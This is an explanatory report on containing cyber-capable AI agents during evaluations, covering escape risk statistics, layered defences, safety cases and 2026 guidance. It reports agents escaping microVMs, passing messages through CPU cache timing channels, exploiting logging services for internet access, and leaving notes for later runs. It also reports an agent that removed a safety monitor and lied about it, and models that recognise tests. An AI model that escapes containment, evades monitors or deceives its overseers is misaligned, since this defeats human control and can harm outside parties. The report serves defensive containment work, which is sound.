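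CIOL also notes that a job's own program can keep running after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. This could matter a great deal on a cyber range, where an agent may already have started a program that scans a network or sends repeated commands to a controller without further output from the model. A range's stop command should therefore also freeze the agent's VM and cut its network connections, after the evaluator has confirmed that any physical equipment will stop safely.

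In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitors that would give the order used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they watched. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable monitors, which read the agent's actions and reasoning. A small laboratory that uses a model over the internet could not copy the first stage, because it has no access to the model's internal activity, but it can still record commands and network traffic.

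### Attacks by OpenAI's own models

Before restarting, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the attackers included the upcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal model. They worked in teams and tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate with agents in other sandboxes. OpenAI gave them its infrastructure's source code, configuration details and documents about possible weaknesses. The tests ran on isolated copies of the research systems and used hundreds of billions of tokens.

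In additional tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner layers had already failed. The agent began outside its sandbox, undetected by the monitors and in full control of its host machine, and tried to reach the internet. This is a good way to test an outer barrier, because a strong sandbox would stop most attempts that started inside it, and the evaluator would learn little about the network controls behind it.

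After July, OpenAI cut many of the cluster's outside connections but deliberately kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. The most important finding, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, was that the agents discovered vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches, tightened the network limits and told the suppliers. The result suggests that the package server was not unusual. Any service that accepts data from a sandbox and can also reach the outside world is a likely indirect path out, including services meant to make the laboratory safer.

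Overall, OpenAI said that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or easy routes that the monitors noticed. If such routes exist, containment depends partly on the monitors and on someone stopping the run in time. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports the company's claim that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get round its security.

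There is reason to doubt how long that will last, since a monitor can make up for a leaky barrier only if the agent cannot reach the monitor. Diario TI, relaying Reuters, reports that METR and Redwood Research announced on October 22 that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work had removed a safety monitor and then lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

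The agents also passed messages between microVMs that had no network connection and no shared files. The VMs ran on the same physical machine, and the agents communicated through timing effects in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on a chip share. They found similar channels in shared storage, competition for processor time, and a component of the offline web. Researchers had already demonstrated a cache channel between two of Amazon's cloud VMs in 2017, but the tests showed that agents can build such a channel themselves.

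These channels are less dangerous than a route to the internet because none of them leads out of the laboratory, both ends have to cooperate, and most of the channels are slow. In most of the tests, OpenAI also told the agents which channel to try or gave them a method. But the channels could let agents pool their discoveries again, as in July, without producing network traffic for a monitor to record. OpenAI has added checks that look for agents trying to coordinate. A firmer remedy is to let only one run use a physical server at a time, so that it has no neighbouring run to exchange messages with. This is affordable on a small range.

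### Fixes for other people's software

Because much of the vulnerable software was open source, the repairs also help other laboratories. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers (which runs containers inside lightweight VMs) and Moby (the basis of Docker). According to Diario TI, the Moby change concerns its system call filter. The Kata Containers flaw let a user in a container gain administrator rights in the surrounding VM but, as far as anyone knows, not on the host. Kata's developers published a warning about the flaw in February 2026, so some of this work began well before the summer's incidents.

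A flaw in Brotli, a compression library from Google, could expose a wide range of software that uses it to unpack data, including Node.js, which runs many web services. An attacker without an account could take control of an affected program by getting it to unpack a malicious file. A testing system may well have such a program outside the sandbox, for instance to unpack an agent's results or display them in a browser. Stronger isolation around the agent would not protect that program, because the laboratory itself moves the file out of the sandbox.

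Brotli's developers fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone recognised it as a vulnerability, but did not release a new version then. Laboratories that installed every official update therefore remained exposed until the corrected versions came out on October 21. A day later, the security company Imperva reported a working attack on a version of Node.js that lacked the fix. An evaluator who installs updates between series of runs could easily be too late. It is safer to let few programs handle an agent's output and to run them, like the recorder's software, in a disposable VM.

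The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. This is encouraging, but it could mean either that the environment became much safer or that these particular models had reached the limit of what they could find. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today. It has reserved computing power for continuous attacks of this kind and made them part of the safety cases, the structured arguments that must justify a training run before it may proceed.

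### How far a virtual machine can be trusted

The same tests produced the strongest evidence so far that agents can escape from VMs. OpenAI's agents combined several flaws to break out of some of the microVMs that separate workloads from their host. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, had reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped even from an up-to-date VM on a developer's Linux machine.

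Neither result gives a probability of escape. OpenAI has not published how many attempts its agents made or how many succeeded, and its agents had inside information about the configuration. That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the source code of common VM software is public and an agent that has taken over a VM can learn a good deal about its virtual devices. Edera's trial pointed to the opposite conclusion, but it used an older and weaker model.

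A VM is still useful because the agent can no longer reach the host directly through any of hundreds of kernel flaws, and has to find and combine rarer ones. But an evaluator testing a model of the Astra generation should also plan for a VM failure. The network block has to be on a separate device, because an agent that takes over the host can change any of the host's settings. OpenAI tests this case with agents in control of their host, and a laboratory can run a modest version with a human tester.

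### Whether to disconnect completely

Some security specialists think the July attack had already shown that restricted networks are inadequate. Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence for a research unit of the security company Sophos, told IT Brew, in *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, that such a test should be "completely air-gapped away from the internet". The autumn findings support his view, because OpenAI kept only a few connections, all for good reasons, and its agents found a weakness in nearly all of them. If no cable or radio link connects the test environment to the internet, a flaw in a logging service cannot give an agent internet access.

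Air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at the sites, in Iowa or elsewhere, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Adler doubts that the added security would justify the burden, particularly for a company that did this alone while its competitors stayed connected. An anonymous security engineer, whose position OpenAI had confirmed, said in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The engineer complained that nearly every post about sandboxes drew five to ten comments asking why the company did not simply unplug its models. The engineer thinks the problem can be solved but is harder than the commenters assume.

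OpenAI's official position lies between these views. The company accepts that a frontier model must never be able to gain unauthorised access to the live internet, but says complete isolation is not feasible for now because running and monitoring the experiments requires some outside connections.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several connections as one. Agents do not need the live internet for most work, as OpenAI now agrees. Logs and metrics only have to leave the cluster, so a data diode could carry them to an isolated recorder. Authentication needs two-way communication, but its server can run inside the cluster. That leaves the researchers' own access from their offices, which is the difficulty Adler describes, and it is a real one for a company whose staff change thousands of experiments across several sites.

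Air-gapping a cyber range is much easier than air-gapping a training cluster. A simulated water works fits on a few servers in one room, its design changes little during a series of runs, and a handful of people can work beside it for a week. The main obstacle is still the link to the language model, which an outside tester usually cannot remove. Adler's argument is a fair objection to air-gapping a whole training cluster, but it is a weak reason for a developer to leave its most dangerous attack tests connected to outside networks.

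However, air-gapping only those tests would not have prevented every incident. OpenAI's agents first misused the package server during ordinary training in the spring, and the September agent was only trying to identify a blogger. A laboratory that completely isolated its cyber tests would still need strong network limits for its other work with the same models.

Anthropic took a similar step about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, while TechCentral.ie says it switched off live web access in internal evaluations. Either version is narrower than OpenAI's policy, which also covers frontier training. The change fits Anthropic's experience, since the four incidents it had reported by August all occurred in evaluations. But those tests ran in an environment supplied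 by Irregular, and a rule for internal evaluations does not automatically bind an outside contractor, so Anthropic would have to require the same restriction of every company that tests its models.

The competitive part of Adler's objection is somewhat weaker now that both companies restrict access, although neither has adopted a full air gap. The pressure to reconnect will probably return, because both sell agents meant to use the live web. OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

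## Estimating the risk of escape before a run

Before the agent starts, evaluators have to judge whether an outside connection, or a series of runs, is worth the risk. They had little published help with this until the autumn. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review from July 2026, noted that researchers had measured agents' attack skills but had given less guidance on containing a capable agent during evaluation.

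The incidents of 2026 suggest assessing the risk in seven steps. The order matters because testing a boundary requires defining it first, and judging the harm of an escape requires knowing what lies beyond the boundary.

| Step | What the evaluator writes down |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The machines, accounts and actions the agent is allowed |
| 2. Connections | Every link and shared service, and what each can reach |
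| 3. Skill | The most difficult escapes and attacks the agent has managed elsewhere |
| 4. Environment test | How often an equally capable agent attacked this set-up, and what got through |
| 5. Consequences | Who would suffer from each possible escape, and how badly |
| 6. Decision | Who accepts the remaining risk, and for which runs |
| 7. Stopping conditions | The events that end a run, and who or what ends it |

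### Scope, connections and skill

The scope needs to be precise enough for a program to enforce, which *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* calls "executable scope". A list of addresses and accounts can serve as a firewall rule and an alert as well as an instruction to the agent, unlike a sentence such as "Attack only the simulated water company", which is only an instruction.

The list of connections should cover the range, the services around it, and any other agents in the test, such as simulated employees or automated defenders. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that agents supporting an evaluation may also behave unsafely, and its design places them inside the sandbox with the agent under test.

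Threat modelling can turn this list into a set of possible escape routes. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the method as working out how an attacker might cause harm and mapping the paths that lead there. Its attackers are people who misuse AI, but the method works equally well with the agent as the attacker. The evaluator starts with the logins and connections the agent has at the beginning of the run and works out what each would give it access to next.

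The agent's skill determines which of these routes are realistic. Escape benchmarks help show whether the agent can exploit published flaws, but the evaluator also needs to know whether it can find new ones. Irregular tests this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days there, including one in a widely used open-source database that gave it control of the database server's process. An evaluator testing a model this capable should assume that it could find a flaw in any service it can contact, even a fully updated one.

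### A five-step path through a shared cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise that resembles the fourth step. For two weeks, the institute's staff used several frontier models to look for faults in its research platform, a cloud system where many researchers run their work. They attacked a staging copy, used for trying out changes, which had the same defences as the production system but no connection to it and no real data.

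AISI assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a virtual machine and wanted to gain more privileges, read other researchers' data or steal credentials. For a containment test, this is like assuming that the agent has already left its own sandbox.

The staff tried three methods. They asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code, let an autonomous agent probe the staging copy, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The code review produced the most warnings of serious faults, but many were harmless, deliberate or already dealt with elsewhere. It was the easiest method to start but took the most human effort, because the most experienced engineers spent so much time sorting the warnings.

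Both of the other methods found a real and unexpected fault in the platform's isolation. An ordinary user could chain five steps to get into other users' workloads and data, without those users doing anything. One model found the path for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the fault.

The path shows that multiplying small probabilities can produce a badly wrong risk estimate. Suppose an engineer had known of all five weaknesses and had given an attacker a one in ten chance of getting past each step. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in 100,000, which looks negligible. But all five weaknesses were present all the time and didn't have to coincide by chance, so the risk depended on whether an attacker could find and combine them. A model did so at low cost.

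The exercise also tested the monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An evaluator who had only recorded "alerting: yes" on a checklist would have overestimated the protection.

AISI gives no count of attempts, so its study can't be used to calculate a probability. The study shows that a small laboratory can afford the fourth step. Every model AISI used found something worth fixing, which suggests that even an older model is worth trying. But if an older model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that a stronger one would find nothing too.

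The strongest available attacker may be the model that the laboratory wants to test, in which case testing the environment is itself a dangerous run. US government guidance from October 2026 addresses this risk by allowing AI attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A disconnected copy such as AISI's meets that condition if it matches the real environment. OpenAI's guidelines, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend first doing a safety analysis, then using checkpoints from the current training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach.

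### What a clean series of trials proves

Suppose an agent tries to escape from the test environment *n* times and fails every time. The risk is not necessarily zero. If the true chance of escape in one run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

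(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The rule is less accurate for short series. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

The true rate may be far below the limit, but an evaluator with no other evidence cannot rule out a 1% chance of escape per run, which is a large risk over a long series of runs. The example below uses 122 runs, the number in AISI's July campaign. Its figures are illustrations, not measurements of any real sandbox.

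If the chance of escape is 1% per run, the chance that no agent escapes in 122 runs is 0.99^122, or about 29%. The chance of at least one escape is therefore about 71%.

To keep the risk of escape for the whole campaign to 1%, the evaluator would need a chance per run of about 1 in 12,000. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take more than 36,000 trials without an escape. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, so at that price the model alone would cost about $6 million. Few laboratories could pay for this, so trials of the complete environment cannot be the only evidence that the risk is low enough.

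A second layer greatly reduces the risk of escape if it fails independently of the first. Suppose each layer fails in 1% of runs and the agent escapes only if both fail. The chance of escape per run is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and the risk over the campaign of 122 runs is 1 − 0.9999^122, or about 1.2%.

Layers also reduce the number of trials needed. The evaluator can run 300 trials against the inner layer and another 300 that start with the inner layer already defeated, as OpenAI did in some of its tests. If all 600 are clean, the upper limit on each layer's failure rate is 1%, and multiplying the two gives 0.01%. Testing both layers together would take 30,000 clean trials to reach the same figure. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

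If a tenth of each layer's failures affect both layers at once, these shared failures occur in 0.1% of runs. Each layer also fails independently in 0.9% of runs, and those failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, of runs. The total risk of escape is about 0.108% per run, or about 12% over the campaign.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of escape per run | Chance of at least one escape in 122 runs |
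|---|---|---|
| One layer that fails 1% of the time | 1% | 71% |
| Two such layers, failing independently | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Two such layers, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 12% |
| Three such layers, with the same shared failures | 0.1% | 11% |

A modest overlap thus makes the risk ten times as large, and a third layer with the same overlap hardly reduces it. Halving the share of common failures would reduce the risk much more, to about 7% for two layers.

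The hypervisor and the firewall can fail together for ordinary reasons. One administrator's password may open both, or both may install updates from the same server. The same engineer may have configured both from one mistaken diagram. Monitoring can also share weaknesses with the agent. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. If the monitor and the agent come from the same family of models, the same argument may well deceive both.

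### Why real runs break the assumptions

The calculation treats runs as independent, each with the same small chance of escape. But a misconfiguration is either present or absent for the whole campaign. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the environment has a hole, and that the agent would find such a hole in 10% of runs. The average chance of escape per run is still 1%, so the expected number of escapes is the same. But the chance of at least one escape in 122 runs falls from 71% to about 10%, because nine times out of ten there is no hole. If there is one, the evaluator should expect about 12 escapes.

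Runs can also affect one another. OpenAI's agents left messages for later runs on a package server, and AISI's agents did so on GitHub, as CyberScoop also reported. Once one agent has recorded a way out, the next doesn't have to search for one. A campaign with shared storage is therefore closer to one long attempt than to 122 separate ones. In the worst case, the evaluator should count campaigns instead of runs. After a single campaign without an escape, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an escape in the next one is 95%. Using fresh machines and separate storage for every run protects the range and makes the statistics more meaningful.

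Even results from perfectly independent trials become outdated when the model changes. According to Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The success rate on the challenges graded easy rose from 14% to 63%. If the chance of escape grew in proportion to the total score, a limit of 1% for Sol would become about 2.5% for Astra, and the campaign risk would rise from 71% to 95%. Nobody has shown that escapes follow this proportion, and the actual increase could be larger. Astra exploited several flaws that Sol did not find, so an escape route that an older model never finds can be practical for its successor.

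Configurations also change, sometimes within a day. An engineer may open a port to repair a fault, or a cloud provider may change a default. Strictly, the results of the 300 trials apply only to the settings tested. Repeating every trial after each small change is impractical, but the evaluator can record the settings, compare them automatically before every run, and repeat the trials for any layer that has changed. A higher token limit should also count as a change.

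An agent may also hold back because it recognises a test. In Anthropic's Siren test, one model showed signs of suspicion in about two-thirds of scenarios. If the same happened in 300 clean trials, a cautious evaluator might count only the 100 in which the model showed no suspicion, which would raise the limit from 1% to 3%. Telling the agent openly to escape removes much of this problem because it no longer has to guess what the evaluator wants, but it could still deliberately hide its ability. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which this blocks further work.

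Most of these problems make the calculated risk too low, so evaluators should use it to compare designs, not as a forecast. They can also use it to identify plans that cannot work. For example, 50 clean trials are too few to support a plan for 1,000 runs, and a laboratory can see this without a better statistical model.

### Consequences and the decision

A 1% chance of escape may be acceptable if the agent would reach only a disposable virtual machine, but not if it could reach a working water plant. The evaluator therefore has to trace each escape route to its end and list the data, credentials and outside systems there. On AISI's platform, the five-step path led to other researchers' workloads, so the damage would have depended on what those researchers were running.

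Harm to outsiders is a realistic risk when AI agents take unauthorised actions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts about 30 disclosed cases of such actions by four developers' agents between July and October 2026, and estimates the real number at more than 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party. The share among all cases may be lower, because developers have more reason to disclose cases with victims.

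Reducing the harm an escape could do is often easier than proving that an escape is unlikely. Deleting an unnecessary cloud login from the host takes minutes, and it helps no matter how clever the agent is. If the worst outcome is still intolerable and the trials cannot rule out a 1% chance of it, the run should not go ahead in that environment.

The decision to accept the remaining risk should not rest only with the team that wants the results. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi on OpenAI's plans, reports that the company's guidelines list approvals by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, along with a record of dissenting views. The blogger would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management can approve a run alone. A small laboratory has no such hierarchy, but it can ask an engineer who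 did not build the range to argue against the run.

An evaluator can approve runs in stages, starting with a few short ones under close supervision and raising the token limit only if nothing unexpected happens. OpenAI took a similar approach after the Hugging Face attack. It assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones produced evidence, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

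OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter controls, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. This is the right default for containment, because a series of trials without an escape can put an upper limit on the estimated risk but can't show that it is zero.

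### Conditions for stopping

The evaluator should choose the stopping conditions before the run, when hope that the agent will finish can't yet bias the choice. Some conditions need no human judgement and should end the run automatically: an unexpected connection at the outer boundary, a failure of the monitor, or any use of a canary (a decoy file or login placed where no permitted activity would touch it).

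Other alerts need a person to respond, and the time allowed has to be shorter than the escape. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Responders then have 30 minutes to clear it, so a run might continue for about an hour. That would have been quick enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which unfolded over days, but an agent that found a password for the laboratory's cloud account could do serious damage in far less time. In the illustrative case of two layers with shared failures, a monitor that stopped half of all escapes in time would cut the campaign risk from 12% to about 6%. An evaluator should claim that reduction only after measuring it in drills.

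Failed escape attempts should also count as incidents. The blog post by thezvi criticises OpenAI's list for leaving out attempts that a barrier stopped or that the model strategically abandoned. Counting these attempts also improves the risk estimate. Complete escapes are too rare to reveal much about the escape rate, but if an inner layer fails in 15 of 300 runs, the evaluator can estimate that layer's failure rate at 5% before anyone outside is harmed. If the assessment assumed 1% for that layer, it was wrong, and the evaluator should pause.

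### A safety case for containment

A safety case brings these steps together in an argument that other people can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. A safety case states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls a system "safe enough" to develop or deploy if it poses no unacceptable risk, even if some risk remains.

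A case for containment must state the use it covers. Its main claim might be that a named model can make 122 attempts on a named range, with fixed settings and a fixed token limit, without an unacceptable risk of affecting anything outside. It would not claim that the model is safe, since the test may exist to show that it is dangerous. The main claim would need at least five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Suitable evidence | What would undermine it |
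|---|---|---|
| The list of connections is complete | Connection tests from every machine, compared with the actual router and cloud settings | A link that nobody recorded |
| An agent this capable is unlikely to cross the boundary | Counted attempts by the same or a stronger model on the same configuration | A new checkpoint, a higher token limit or a changed setting |
| The layers rarely fail together | A record of the software, passwords and staff accounts behind each layer, and tests that begin with one layer defeated | One login that controls both |
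| Someone or something would stop an escape in time | Unannounced drills with a measured time to halt | A monitor that the agent can reach or deceive |
| An escape would do limited harm | A search of the host and neighbouring systems for data and credentials | A forgotten password |

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues that a sandbox test result can be interpreted only together with the sandbox's boundary, the evidence recorded, the containment in force and the assumptions about remaining risk. "No escapes in 300 trials" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also states which model made the attempts, from what starting point and with how many tokens.

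The person who builds the range is poorly placed to judge the case. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends an independent verifier who compares the evidence with criteria set in advance and can run additional tests. It also recommends withholding the monitors' findings from the agents. An agent that learned which actions had raised an alert could avoid them next time, and the evidence that the monitor works would no longer be reliable.

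The main objection to a safety case is that it covers only the dangers its writers thought of. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to achieve for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process, with possible review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board.

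The objection weakens claims about containment less than claims about a model's intentions, because an engineer can inspect a firewall or remove a cable without understanding why the model acts as it does. But engineers who knew AISI's cloud platform well had still missed the fault in it. A credible case should therefore include a search for escape routes by people or models who did not write the case, and an account of what would limit the harm from a route that nobody has found.

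### Guidance published in 2026

NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the most relevant official guidance on October 16. It consists of ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased models with reduced safeguards, the kind that most cyber evaluations use.

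The document's most useful advice, as summarised in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is that operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Operators should therefore never guess that the first layer's chance of failure is close to zero. According to the summary, they should also carry out a structured risk assessment before a run, which can cover several runs at once, and start only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk.

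Several practices would also make the risk calculation more reliable. Single-use infrastructure helps keep runs independent. Investigators should check important findings with people and with models from outside the agent's family to reduce the chance of a shared blind spot. After an incident, operators should test every containment mechanism before restarting and confirm that the improved controls would have caught the failure, for instance by replaying it. They should also treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

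The agencies advise letting agents reach only destinations on an approved list, through a monitored gateway. That gateway would be an indirect path like OpenAI's package server, so a range that needs no outside destination should not have a gateway.

The practices define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits. This excludes actions that an outside attacker induces, for example by planting instructions in a web page. The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that this exclusion leaves a blind spot, and that the guidance addresses developers but ignores the organisations their agents attack. The first objection matters more for a risk assessment. An evaluator should include attacker-induced actions in the estimate, because a victim is no better off if an attacker prompted the agent.

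Other guidance is less specific. In May, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more than 100 recommendations on agents, summarised in Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The recommendations are mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and the advice to begin with low-risk tasks is of little use to a laboratory whose task is a cyberattack. NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guide and may add a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

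The industry has published less than it has promised. In its August 7 statement, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk evaluations. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A common standard would be most useful if it required developers to use the same format to report the number of runs, the near misses and the conditions of each test. Several laboratories together might complete 36,000 comparable trials, which any one of them is unlikely to do alone.
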